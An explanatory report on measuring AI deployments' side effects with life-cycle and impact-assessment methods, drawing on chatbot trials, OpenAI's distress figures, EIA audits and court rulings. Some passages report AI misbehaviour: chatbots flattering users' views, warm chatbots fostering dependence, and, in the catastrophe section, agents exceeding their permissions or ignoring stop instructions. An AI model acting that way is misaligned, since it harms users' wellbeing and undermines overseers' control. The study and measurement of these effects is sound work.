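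Fixed lists also protect people who are not consulted about what the inventory should include. Tenants and staff meeting in one city are unlikely to bring up the toxicity of chip manufacturing or the wages of data workers in Kenya. Those effects will probably be left out unless a rule requires the assessor to consider them.

One argument against a fixed list is that it goes out of date. Rohde and colleagues reviewed academic papers from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots popular, and focused on supervised machine learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Their indicators cover dependence on a chatbot for company only through the broader idea of addictive design. Any list that a standards body adopts now will have similar gaps in a few years. A long compulsory list also encourages people to fill boxes with whatever data they can find, as with the pay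 gap among Glovo's staff, and this could leave them less time for the effects that matter most in a particular place. The important effects also differ widely between deployments. Loss of skill may be the main concern for an AI that helps doctors read scans, but it hardly arises for one that adjusts the heating at night.

The case for a fixed list is strongest for effects that are far away, well understood and similar across deployments, such as electricity use, emissions, water use, metals, toxicity and supply-chain working conditions. Effects on users, staff and institutions depend on the local setting, so there is a stronger case for choosing them afresh for each deployment. A sensible inventory would therefore have a short compulsory list of supply-chain effects and a few basic headings for effects on people, such as employment, skills, health, privacy and access to services. The assessor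 would work with the people affected to fill in the details under these headings, and could add new headings.

Such a core list needs a rule for empty entries. PSILCA's scale has a separate value for "no data", and an inventory of AI side effects should likewise distinguish between "assessed and found to be negligible", "not relevant, for the following reason" and "not assessed". If the housing office's inventory had "not assessed" beside staff skills, the managers would at least know that nobody had looked. They could then give a few staff members a short test on tenancy law before the chatbot goes live and repeat it a year later.

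## Can effects on people be measured and added up like emissions?

Suppose the housing staff's average score on the tenancy law test falls from 80 to 70 in the chatbot's first year. The inventory can record this 10-point drop as lost skill. To add it to the chatbot's emissions, an assessor would need a conversion factor, similar to the characterisation factor that converts a kilogram of methane into about 30 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent.

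### What a characterisation factor assumes

The whole of an LCA fits into one line of algebra, which van Dulmen, Blanco Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the landscape of social assessment methods*, use as their standard for social methods too:

h = Q B A⁻¹ f

In this formula, f is the functional unit, such as a thousand answers. A⁻¹ gives the amount of each supply-chain process those answers require, B gives the flows from each process, and Q contains the characterisation factors. The result, h, is the list of impacts. The formula contains only multiplication and addition, so two thousand answers have exactly twice the impact of one thousand.

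Assuming that harm grows in proportion to the amount emitted is a good approximation for greenhouse gases, because one deployment's emissions are tiny compared with what is already in the atmosphere. Many social effects have thresholds instead. A pay cut of €100 a month takes an Italian delivery rider on €720 below the living wage of €630, while a rider on €1,900 stays far above it. Van Dulmen and colleagues add that the ideal amount of an emission is zero, whereas many social indicators, such as wages and a company's contribution to the economy, have an ideal level somewhere in the middle.

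Addition also fails when effects interact. If the housing office closes its service counter, perhaps 10 tenants lose access to help, because the others can phone. If it closes the phone line and keeps the counter, a different 10 might lose access. Closing both could cut off 200 tenants who don't use the internet, but adding a fixed factor for each closure would give only 20.

Analysts who use a standard factor also assume that it matters little who is affected, where and when. They sometimes use regional factors for water, but the same effect varies much more from person to person than from river to river. If the chatbot saves 1,000 tenants five minutes each, it saves about 83 hours in total. But a tenant who misses an eviction deadline because the phone line is gone may lose a home, and an inventory that counted only hours would still record a clear gain.

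Finally, a factor needs a known path from cause to effect. In *Social organisational LCA for the academic activity of the University*, an assessment of the University of the Basque Country, Erauskin-Tolosa, Bueno and colleagues (2021) say that this link is weaker in S-LCA because social impacts have many causes, which makes the method less useful for decisions. Accidents at work probably rise with the hours worked, so they meet the assumptions better than most effects on people.

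### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known count of an effect on chatbot users. The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so the share corresponds to about 1.2 million people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that weekly users had reached 1 billion by 2026, which would mean about 1.5 million people at the same share.

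OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Adding the three shares together would count some users more than once.

The count itself is uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that detecting enough of the real cases means accepting some false positives. To use invented figures, if 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and the system detected 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.08% + 0.07% = 0.15% of users, and almost half of them would be false alarms.

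In LCA terms, the 1.2 million is a flow, like kilowatt-hours of electricity. It belongs in an inventory, but it does not show how ChatGPT affects the risk of suicide. To estimate that effect, an assessor first needs a baseline. SAMHSA (2026), the American agency for mental health and substance use, reports that 1.8% of adults in the United States made a suicide plan in 2025 and 0.9% attempted suicide. These are annual figures from a survey of one country, so they are not directly comparable with a weekly share of users worldwide. If each person who made a plan had it for four weeks of the year, about 0.14% of adults would have one in any given week. If they had it for one week, the share would be about 0.03%. OpenAI's figure could therefore mean that ChatGPT's users are at ordinary risk or at several times the ordinary risk. If their risk is higher, the reason could be that people in distress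 seek out the chatbot.

An assessor also needs the average effect on each person, compared with what that person would otherwise have done, such as calling a friend, calling a helpline or telling nobody. Suppose the conversations prevent suicide attempts by two people in 10,000 and lead to attempts by one in 10,000. With 1.2 million people a week, there would be 120 fewer attempts. If the rates were reversed, there would be 120 more. Researchers have reported evidence of both benefit and harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and also research suggesting that chatbots can reduce suicidal thoughts.

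OpenAI's tests of its safeguards cannot fill this gap. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated version of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad answers. The tests also grade only the replies, not what happened to people afterwards. A dangerous reply is a malfunction, but even a chatbot that always replied well could have a side effect if it led people to stop confiding in their friends. OpenAI could learn more by introducing new safeguards in some regions before others and comparing the rates of hospital admissions for self-harm.

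### What trials of chatbots have found

Loneliness and dependence are easier to study than suicide, because they are common enough for a trial of a few hundred people to detect effects on them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to studying an ordinary office tool. The trial randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly to be productive, so the loneliness was strictly a side effect. In written answers, some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the AI.

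The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. The trial found no significant change in their general emotional state. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey, but the two-week group reported still using AI less.

Zhao and colleagues also tested something close to LCA's assumption that effects are proportional to use. If loneliness rose with the amount of use, people who used AI for longest each day should have benefited most from stopping, but daily use made no measurable difference to the benefit. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of their routines, and a factor per message or per minute would not capture this difference.

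Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. They adjusted the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest, so the response was not linear. The median model released in 2025 was already in the range where attachment rises with warmth.

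This trial also produced the figure that most resembles a characterisation factor. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more grew sadder at parting from the chatbot even though they liked it less, a pattern the researchers interpret as a sign of dependence. Applied to 2,300 tenants, the figure would predict 100 extra cases. But it comes from people who chatted every weekday, so it is a poor guide to tenants who ask about a repair twice a year. The pattern is also a statistical profile, not a diagnosis, and the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health over the month.

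The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what its users are compared with. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They divided the participants into nine groups, which differed in conversation topic and in whether the chatbot used text or voice. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. Participants who used the chatbot more became lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer.

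In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing word games, and found no overall effect on social health. A trial of this size would probably miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues measured. People who saw Replika as more human reported a larger impact on their relationships, so the app may have affected a minority of users even though there was no effect on average.

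*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people that compared a chatbot that flattered its users' views with a neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people, so an assessor who counted only hours of social contact would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

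Pooling trials does not yet help much. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials of loneliness with 190 participants. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so a factor based on this estimate could have either sign. Results also varied between the trials far more than chance would explain. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that researchers have documented harms such as dependence in some subgroups but have not quantified them as causal effects on whole populations.

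Observational studies can follow people for longer, but they give weaker evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, another companion service, and linked sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being about a year later. Only 37% of them answered the second survey. In contrast, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a randomised trial, found that a single session with a purpose-built chatbot reduced distress after a breakup. Reducing distress was the chatbot's intended function, so the result cannot serve as a factor for the side effects of a general assistant.

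### Scoring performance or modelling causes

S-LCA practitioners have two ways of assessing social effects without such trials. The reference scale approach rates a company or industry against set levels, as Ruggeri and colleagues did for Italian food delivery. The impact pathway approach models a chain of cause and effect that ends in human well-being. For example, the Preston pathway uses the relationship between economic activity and life expectancy, and the Wilkinson pathway uses the one between income inequality and health. The impact pathway approach is closer to environmental LCA, but van Dulmen and colleagues knew of no practical case studies of this approach, so they compared only reference scale methods.

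The PSILCA database turns its ratings into numbers by multiplying the hours of labour behind a product by a factor for the level of risk. Each step up the scale normally multiplies the factor by ten, so 1,000 high-risk hours count as 10,000 medium-risk hours. Erauskin-Tolosa and colleagues checked this against data for fatal accidents. PSILCA rates an industry as medium risk if 15 to 25 workers in 100,000 die each year, and as high risk if 25 to 40 do. The midpoints are 20 and 32.5, so a high-risk hour is about 1.6 times as dangerous as a medium-risk one, and the 1,000 hours should count as roughly 1,600 medium-risk hours. The researchers replaced PSILCA's factors with ones based on such midpoints.

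Van Dulmen and colleagues applied five methods to the same T-shirt. An Indian supplier spins the yarn, a factory in Bangladesh makes the shirt and a German brand sells it.

| Method | Form of the result | Example from the T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| PSILCA with working hours | Medium-risk hours per T-shirt | Yarn-making counts as "very high risk" for access to drinking water |
| PSILCA with direct values | Average conditions along the chain | "Very high risk" for the protection of indigenous people, but no way to trace where |
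| Checklist of labour standards | Full, partial or no compliance | The German brand meets most of the requirements |
| Due diligence roadmap | Priorities, by likelihood and severity | "Urgent action" on weeks of over 60 hours in Bangladesh |
| Subcategory Assessment Method | Grades from A to D for each company | The factory in Bangladesh gets D for pay and A for child labour |

The results differed considerably in kind, depth and topic, and van Dulmen and colleagues warn that a company which picks one method may overlook important problems. The roadmap and the grades both showed low pay and long hours at the factory in Bangladesh, but they conflicted on equality. The roadmap labelled discrimination against women "stop", while the factory got an A for equal opportunities. This may be because the roadmap starts from known risks in the country's garment industry, whereas the grades are based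 on the companies' own answers to a survey.

Only the two PSILCA methods relate their results to a functional unit, as LCA requires, and both have serious flaws. The working-hours method links every social problem to hours of labour, including problems that labour doesn't cause, such as illiteracy in the region around a spinning mill. It also estimates the hours from prices, so if the company hosting the housing chatbot doubled its fees and changed nothing else, the calculated social risk would double too.

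Van Dulmen and colleagues conclude that S-LCA should quantify only the few indicators that scale with the product, and that assessors should use qualitative methods for the rest. They base this on a single illustrative case, but the conclusion fits the chatbot well. Assessors can use the formula for accidents in server factories, but they need a written assessment of a tenant's ability to challenge a decision.

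### Common units, normalisation and weighting

Even if every effect had a reliable figure, the figures would be in different units. For effects on health, analysts often use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which combines early death and illness:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with an illness × severity of the illness

Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A death 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs. Two years of depression with a severity of 0.3 count as 0.6 DALYs, so one such death counts as much as 50 of these cases of depression. Environmental LCA already uses DALYs to combine the harm from fine particles, toxic chemicals and other pollution.

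Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) would be a suitable measure for accidents and perhaps for depression among chatbot users. Loneliness is not a disease, so it would count only to the extent that it leads to one, and a loss of privacy or skill would not count. Adding up DALYs also means treating an hour of healthy life lost by each of 8,760 people as equal to a year lost by one person, which is a moral judgement that many people would reject.

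The more general method has two steps. Normalisation divides each result by a reference value, such as the amount the present service causes, to remove the units. Weighting then multiplies each normalised result by a number that reflects its importance, and the analyst adds up the products. Suppose the housing office is comparing two chatbots on three side effects, each measured per year. All the figures are invented, and lower is better.

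| Side effect | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Present telephone service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes CO2 equivalent) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Tenants who give up without an answer | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Unpaid overtime (hours) | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Relative to the telephone service, A's results are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and B's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. With equal weights, A scores (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.53 and B scores 0.37, so B is better. Other choices reverse the ranking:

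| Choice | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.53 | 0.37 | B |
| 80% for tenants who give up, 10% for each of the others | 0.30 | 0.46 | A |
| Equal weights, but emissions relative to the whole housing office's 100 tonnes | 0.29 | 0.31 | A |

In the last row the weights are equal again, and only the reference value for emissions has changed. Normalisation can decide the result just as weighting can, even though it can look like a technical step.

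ISO 14044 forbids weighting in any LCA meant to support a public claim that a company's product is better than a competitor's, or as good. Weights express values, so reasonable people could reach different rankings from the same measurements. A supplier could also try many sets of weights and publish the one that favours its product. The standard allows weighting for other purposes, including a company's internal decisions.

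### A single score or a table?

The argument for a single score is that somebody has to make the trade-off anyway. A manager who reads the table and picks chatbot A has implicitly given the tenants a large weight, and nobody can check whether they would use the same weight next time. Published weights make the judgement visible and consistent across deployments. They also help when there are too many indicators to keep in mind, and Van Dulmen and colleagues note that the roughly 70 in current use make S-LCA results hard to synthesise.

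A table shows who bears each effect, which a score hides. In a score, enough small savings of time can always outweigh a tenant losing a home, but a city may believe that some harms are unacceptable however large the benefits. A score also mixes good data with bad. If the figure for emissions is accurate to within 10% and the figure for tenants who give up is a guess, the two chatbots' totals still look equally reliable.

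For an AI deployment, the table should come first, because few of the effects on people have reliable factors. If one chatbot is better on every row, nobody needs weights. If not, the assessor can calculate the weight at which the ranking changes. In the example, if emissions and overtime share the remaining weight equally, A becomes the better choice once the weight on tenants who give up exceeds 57% of the total. The managers then only have to decide whether it should be that high, which is easier than agreeing on exact weights.

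### Rare catastrophic outcomes

Suicidal crises are rare among ChatGPT's users, but it has a billion users a week, so there are enough cases to count. That isn't possible for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI system causing mass deaths. LCA has had a similar gap for decades. Studies of nuclear power usually cover normal operation and leave severe accidents to separate risk assessments.

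A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a very rare one won't happen. If 1,000 independent deployments have run without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 0.3% per deployment, by a standard statistical rule. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million deployments without a catastrophe. Deployments that run on the same model are also not independent, since one flaw could affect them all.

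The usual substitute for a count is the expected value, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the damage. Suppose a deployment's ordinary side effects come to 5 DALYs and it might also contribute to a disaster causing 10 million DALYs of harm. If the probability is one in a billion, the disaster adds 0.01 DALYs and an assessor could ignore it. If the probability is one in 100,000, it adds 100 DALYs and outweighs the ordinary side effects. Informed people can disagree by that much about an unprecedented event, so the total would depend mainly on whose estimate the assessor used.

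Counting near misses is a partial remedy available to operators. For an AI agent with access to other computer systems, the inventory could record how often it exceeded its permissions or ignored an instruction to stop. These counts can show whether the risk is rising, but nobody has a factor for converting near misses into a fraction of a catastrophe.

Leaving the catastrophe out would amount to setting it at zero, as with land-use change in the biofuel scores. The treatment of chemicals is a better model. Van Dulmen and colleagues point out that LCA and risk assessment strengthen each other there while remaining separate methods. The inventory could refer to a separate risk assessment that describes how the catastrophe might happen, gives the range of probabilities, names who estimated each one, and lists the safeguards. One sentence might be enough for the housing chatbot, which can only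 answer questions about rent and repairs, but an agent that controls part of a power grid would need a full study.

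## How well has environmental impact assessment worked?

An environmental impact statement lists different kinds of effects side by side without adding them up, as the table for the housing office's two chatbots did. Governments have required these statements for more than fifty years, so there is a long record of how well assessors predict a project's effects and how decision-makers use the predictions.

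The United States began environmental impact assessment with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969. NEPA requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, but it doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. In the first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 statements, according to Paul Culhane's chapter in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). By then more than two dozen American states, Canada and most of the European Community had adopted similar procedures.

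### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Culhane's team checked whether the forecasts in environmental impact statements had been right. From a random sample of 150, they chose 29 projects that were far enough along to check, including dams, roads, nuclear facilities and housing. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a number, almost two thirds were purely verbal, and only one gave a numerical probability. The team used official records and 120 interviews to find out what had happened in 239 cases.

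| How the forecast compared with the outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Consistent, but mostly because the forecast was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Partly wrong, or unclear | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly wrong, or a harm missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

A vague forecast can be correct across a wide range of outcomes. For example, the impact statement for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, forecast that local schools had enough capacity for the new residents' children. Enrolment at the nearest school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have held even if the development had doubled the number of pupils.

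Some specific forecasts failed badly. An impact statement on a suburb in Virginia ruled out any possibility of bullets overshooting a nearby firing range. In April 1983, stray bullets fired by military police hit several houses and gardens. Near Boston, the Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a harbour channel by predicting that larger tankers would use it. The power station that received most of those tankers closed at about the time the work finished, and the number of large ships fell. Better modelling of the channel would not have prevented this error, which came from a change outside the project.

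Ralf Buckley published a less favorable result for Australia in 1991. He scored numerical predictions by how close they came to the measured impact, and their average accuracy was 44%. It was 33% where the impact was more severe than predicted and 53% where it was milder or as predicted. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, which reports the study second-hand, gives the sample as 181 impact statements, but 181 is more likely the number of individual predictions, since few projects had monitoring data good enough for a test.

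In the United Kingdom, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and project documents to check 865 predictions from 28 projects for *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*. They could test only 488 of the predictions. Of these, 383 were accurate or nearly so, which is 79% of those tested and 44% of all 865. The other 377 were untestable, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effect depended on time.

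In a later audit, Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues (2012) compared bird deaths at 20 wind farms in southern Spain with the risk the impact studies had predicted, and found no clear relationship. They suggested that future studies assess each turbine separately, because the danger varies within a site.

The percentages from these audits are not comparable because Buckley measured how far predicted numbers were from actual ones, while the American and British auditors sorted forecasts into categories, some of which a vague forecast could easily fit. Peter Duinker, another contributor to the Canadian volume, argued that it is better for an assessor to be "quantitative and wrong" than "qualitative and untestable". Culhane disagreed. He considered the forecast about the schools sensible and useful, and thought Congress had wanted agencies to think about consequences and expose their plans to scrutiny,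 not to supply data for auditors. Culhane is right that a verbal warning can improve a decision, but Duinker's standard is better for any effect that someone intends to monitor, because an agency cannot learn from a forecast that no outcome could contradict.

The audits' findings on omissions are more encouraging. Culhane found only three unanticipated impacts, and Wood and colleagues found only six. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also describes complete omissions as rare, but over- and underprediction as common. But auditors who rely on existing records and interviews may also miss effects that nobody has looked for. The one harmful surprise in the American sample, a dredging project that stirred up toxic sediment in a harbour, was discovered only because later research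 showed that the sediment was toxic.

### Why assessments go wrong

**The developer pays for the study.** In Britain the developer commissions the environmental statement, and in the United States a federal agency is responsible for it but often relies on consultants paid by the developer. Whether an impact counts as "significant" is usually a matter of judgement, so a consultant who wants more work can favour the client without falsifying anything.

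*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 statements from seven countries. All relied on professional judgement for most or all decisions about significance, and 69% did not clearly describe their criteria. In the statements that rated impacts both before and after planned mitigation, assessors expected mitigation to make all but 22 of the 447 significant impacts it applied to insignificant. None of the 68 statements documented both how well a mitigation measure would work and how uncertain that was. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that few significant impacts might remain because EIA stops harmful projects before this stage, but without evidence for the mitigation, a reader cannot tell whether the low number reflects good project design or optimistic assessment.

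The problem is older than EIA. Another chapter of the Environment Canada volume describes how Jefferson Davis, the American secretary of war, compared routes for a transcontinental railway in the 1850s. Davis, later president of the Confederacy, recommended the southernmost route, which would have benefited the southern states. His reports also failed to mention the near-extinction of the bison, which became one of the railway's worst effects.

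**Assessors can leave out inconvenient effects by choosing a short period or a small area.** Singh and colleagues examined nine impact statements for mines that risked releasing acidic water. Most predicted impacts for no more than four years after the mine closed, although such pollution can last for decades or centuries. Only one used a period in line with the scientific evidence.

Scoping also fails by letting in too much. Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, explain that developers fear a legal challenge over a missing topic more than the cost of an extra chapter. They cite an average length of 700 pages for American statements, when the rules limited them to 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Statements for British offshore wind farms had reached almost 10,000 pages by 2013. Few decision-makers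 will read that much, so an awkward effect may go unnoticed even if it is reported.

To shorten the reports, Bond and colleagues would leave out chapters on matters that other laws already control, such as water pollution that requires a licence. They would also charge the developer an annual fee for each environmental topic the assessment covers, to pay for managing the impact. The fee would discourage padding, but it would also give developers a reason to leave out topics that matter. Bond and colleagues expect environmental agencies and the threat of legal action to prevent this, though they describe many of those agencies as underfunded. Their proposal draws on experience and existing literature, and nobody has yet tested it.

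**Alternatives can be token.** By the time the study begins, the developer has usually bought or leased a site and chosen a technology. British rules require the developer to describe the reasonable alternatives it has studied, so the developer largely controls the list. In the United States, an agency can shorten the list by defining the project's purpose narrowly. If the purpose is "a 90 MW data centre on this site", a smaller centre or one in a colder region doesn't meet it, which leaves only details such as the type of cooling to compare.

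**Cumulative effects** are easily missed because each developer assesses only one project. Suppose six data centres each take 4% of a river's flow in a dry summer, and the authority regards anything below 5% as insignificant. All six can pass, although together they take 24%. Impacts can also worsen one another, since warm discharge water does more harm in a shallow river. Singh and colleagues found that only 4% of statements considered whether combined impacts might be larger or smaller than their sum. None proposed extra mitigation for cumulative impacts, perhaps because a developer has no power over its neighbours' sites.

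**Uncertainty goes unstated.** EIANZ suggests that practitioners may be unaware of the uncertainty in their forecasts, or may want to appear confident and avoid challenge. A forecast that a data centre will use "between 20 and 200 million litres" of water a year may be more honest than one of 60 million, but opponents can quote the higher figure. If the decision-maker receives only the single figure, they cannot allow for the risk that it is wrong.

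**Monitoring stops after approval.** In most countries the formal procedure ends with the decision. Bond and colleagues point out that this leaves the developer with a one-off cost and no responsibility for unforeseen impacts, which fall on society instead. Builders also rarely follow the exact design that the assessors studied. Without monitoring, nobody finds out which predictions failed, so the next consultant may repeat the mistakes. Culhane had particular trouble finding data on physical and biological impacts, which NEPA was meant to reduce.

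### Does EIA change decisions?

EIA rarely stops a project outright. When Singh and colleagues collected their data, authorities had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4% and not yet decided on the other 18%. They had therefore approved about 95% of the projects they had decided on.

The approval rate is a poor measure of an assessment's influence, because a developer who expects an assessment may change the design before submitting it for approval. An American agency can also skip the full statement if mitigation keeps a project's impacts from being significant, which gives developers a reason to move a road away from a wetland or choose quieter machinery. Such a project is counted as an approval without a full statement, even if the law has made it much less harmful.

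The audits provide some support for this defence. Mitigation promises were among the most reliable forecasts that Culhane checked, with 22 of 35 rated as close to the outcome. Six case studies in Western Australia suggest that identifying an issue often led managers to act on it, whether or not the prediction was accurate. In the United States, the environmental statement for the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory was useful without forecasting the date or size of a fire. Reviewers of the draft raised the danger of wildfire, and the laboratory cleared trees and brush around vulnerable buildings before a large fire burned across the site in May 2000.

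Publication also gives residents information they would struggle to get themselves, although some groups have more influence than others. Singh and colleagues found that developers had consulted business groups in 88% of the sampled cases and community organisations in 51%. Only the statements from New Zealand specified that stakeholders' views had directly shaped which impacts counted as significant. Elsewhere, developers typically recorded local concerns or responded to them at meetings, and experts decided what was significant.

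People with firm opinions may select the evidence that suits them. Bond and colleagues argue that a shorter report would reduce this bias and save time by allowing an intuitive decision, and they cite research suggesting that people who deliberate for longer can become more biased towards their existing views. That research is a weak basis for encouraging quick decisions about a dam or a power station, where the important effects may be unfamiliar. A short report could instead give decision-makers more time to consider the few effects that matter.

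Courts enforce the procedure but generally do not decide whether a project is good for the environment. They can annul an approval if the authority skipped a required step or ignored relevant information, but the authority may then complete the missing work and approve the same project again. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours faster permitting, examined NEPA cases in the federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but an average of 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental review and the end of the case.

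### Cost and delay

The direct cost of an assessment is small for most large projects. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that few agencies tracked what they spent on NEPA. The Department of Energy did, and its median payment to contractors for a full environmental impact statement was $1.4 million between 2003 and 2012. A few very expensive studies raised the average to $6.6 million. The median would be 0.14% of the cost of a $1 billion data centre.

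Delay can cost much more than the study itself. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years. A year's delay to a data centre that would earn $100 million a year could cost its owner about 70 times as much as the median study. But the 4.5 years include time when developers were redesigning projects, seeking money or waiting for other permits, so dropping the statement would not save all of it. Full statements also make up less than 1% of NEPA reviews. For nearly all the rest, an agency either writes a shorter assessment or applies a categorical exclusion, a rule that a class of actions normally has no significant effects. In 2023 Congress limited full statements to two years, with extensions where necessary.

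Bond and colleagues think perhaps the greatest threat to EIA's future is that its supporters cannot show it is worth its cost. Critics can point to the expense and years of delay, while defenders must estimate how much harm EIA prevented. Like a claim of avoided emissions, that estimate needs a baseline, and nobody knows what developers would have proposed without the law. EIA is under political threat in England, where a 2023 act gave ministers the power to replace it with a new system of "environmental outcomes reports".

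### Two rulings on where effects end

Even a thorough assessment must leave out some effects. In recent cases about oil, the supreme courts of the United Kingdom and the United States set different limits on which effects an assessment must cover.

In the first, Surrey County Council had allowed a company to expand an oil site at Horse Hill and extract oil there for 20 years. The environmental statement counted about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions from the site itself, but not the more than 10 million tonnes that would come from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the permission. In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour by three votes to two.

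The majority reasoned that the combustion emissions were an effect of extracting the oil, even though they would occur elsewhere and after refining, because everyone in the case agreed that someone would inevitably burn it. The developer could also estimate the emissions easily from the amount of oil. The majority contrasted this with a factory that makes steel, which customers might use in so many different products that nobody could meaningfully estimate those products' emissions when the factory applies for permission. The two dissenting judges thought that the law covered the effects of the project itself, and that national governments were better placed than a county council to deal with emissions from using oil.

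Under *Finch*, an authority must know about the emissions before it decides, but it may still grant permission. The figure of more than 10 million tonnes is a gross total, so it includes emissions from any oil that would only replace another producer's. A consequential assessment would subtract those emissions.

The American case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approves railways published an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the board had not fully analysed the effects of extra drilling in the basin and of refining the oil on the Gulf coast. The US Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0.

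Five justices held that NEPA does not require an agency to assess separate projects upstream or downstream, even if its decision makes them more likely. They also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of a statement. The other three agreed with the result for a narrower reason. They concluded that the board had no authority to reject a railway because of the harm its cargo might cause, so studying that harm could not have affected the decision.

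The narrower reason has some practical appeal, since a report should help someone make a decision. But if no agency has authority over the combined effect, this rule leaves it out of every report. The rule also prevents the public from learning about a consequence that Congress might want to control.

The emissions from a data centre's electricity resemble those from burning the oil in *Finch*, because the servers cannot run without power and the developer can estimate how much they will use. The emissions that customers cause with the help of AI are closer to the steel. When a developer applies for planning permission, nobody knows whether the servers will answer tenants' questions or help an oil company drill, so the assessment will probably still leave out second-order effects. In the United States, an agency that approves a gas pipeline to a data centre could probably treat the data centre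 as a separate project.

### Data centres without an EIA in Britain and Ireland

English planning rules do not automatically require an EIA for data centres. The planning authority usually has to decide whether significant effects are likely without the evidence that a full assessment would provide. Opponents have therefore focused on this screening decision.

The case at Iver, in Buckinghamshire, is the clearest example so far. Leigh Day (2025), the law firm that represents the campaign groups, describes the project as a 90 MW facility on a former landfill site in the Green Belt, where planning policy restricts building. The local council refused permission, but the deputy prime minister overruled it. The government conceded its error in January 2026, but the developer kept defending the permission. Leigh Day (2026) reports that the High Court allowed the claim to proceed.

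By December 2026 Foxglove, one of the two groups, was describing the case as won. *NEW CASE* (McGregor, 2026), an article on the group's website, says the case established that developers' environmental commitments are legally binding. The government conceded a narrower point in January, that officials could not rely on mitigation to avoid an EIA without securing it. *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review*, a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, calls the concession a "procedural capitulation" and not a change in policy on data centres. A developer can still avoid an EIA by promising mitigation, provided the promise is enforceable and the mitigation would prevent any significant effect.

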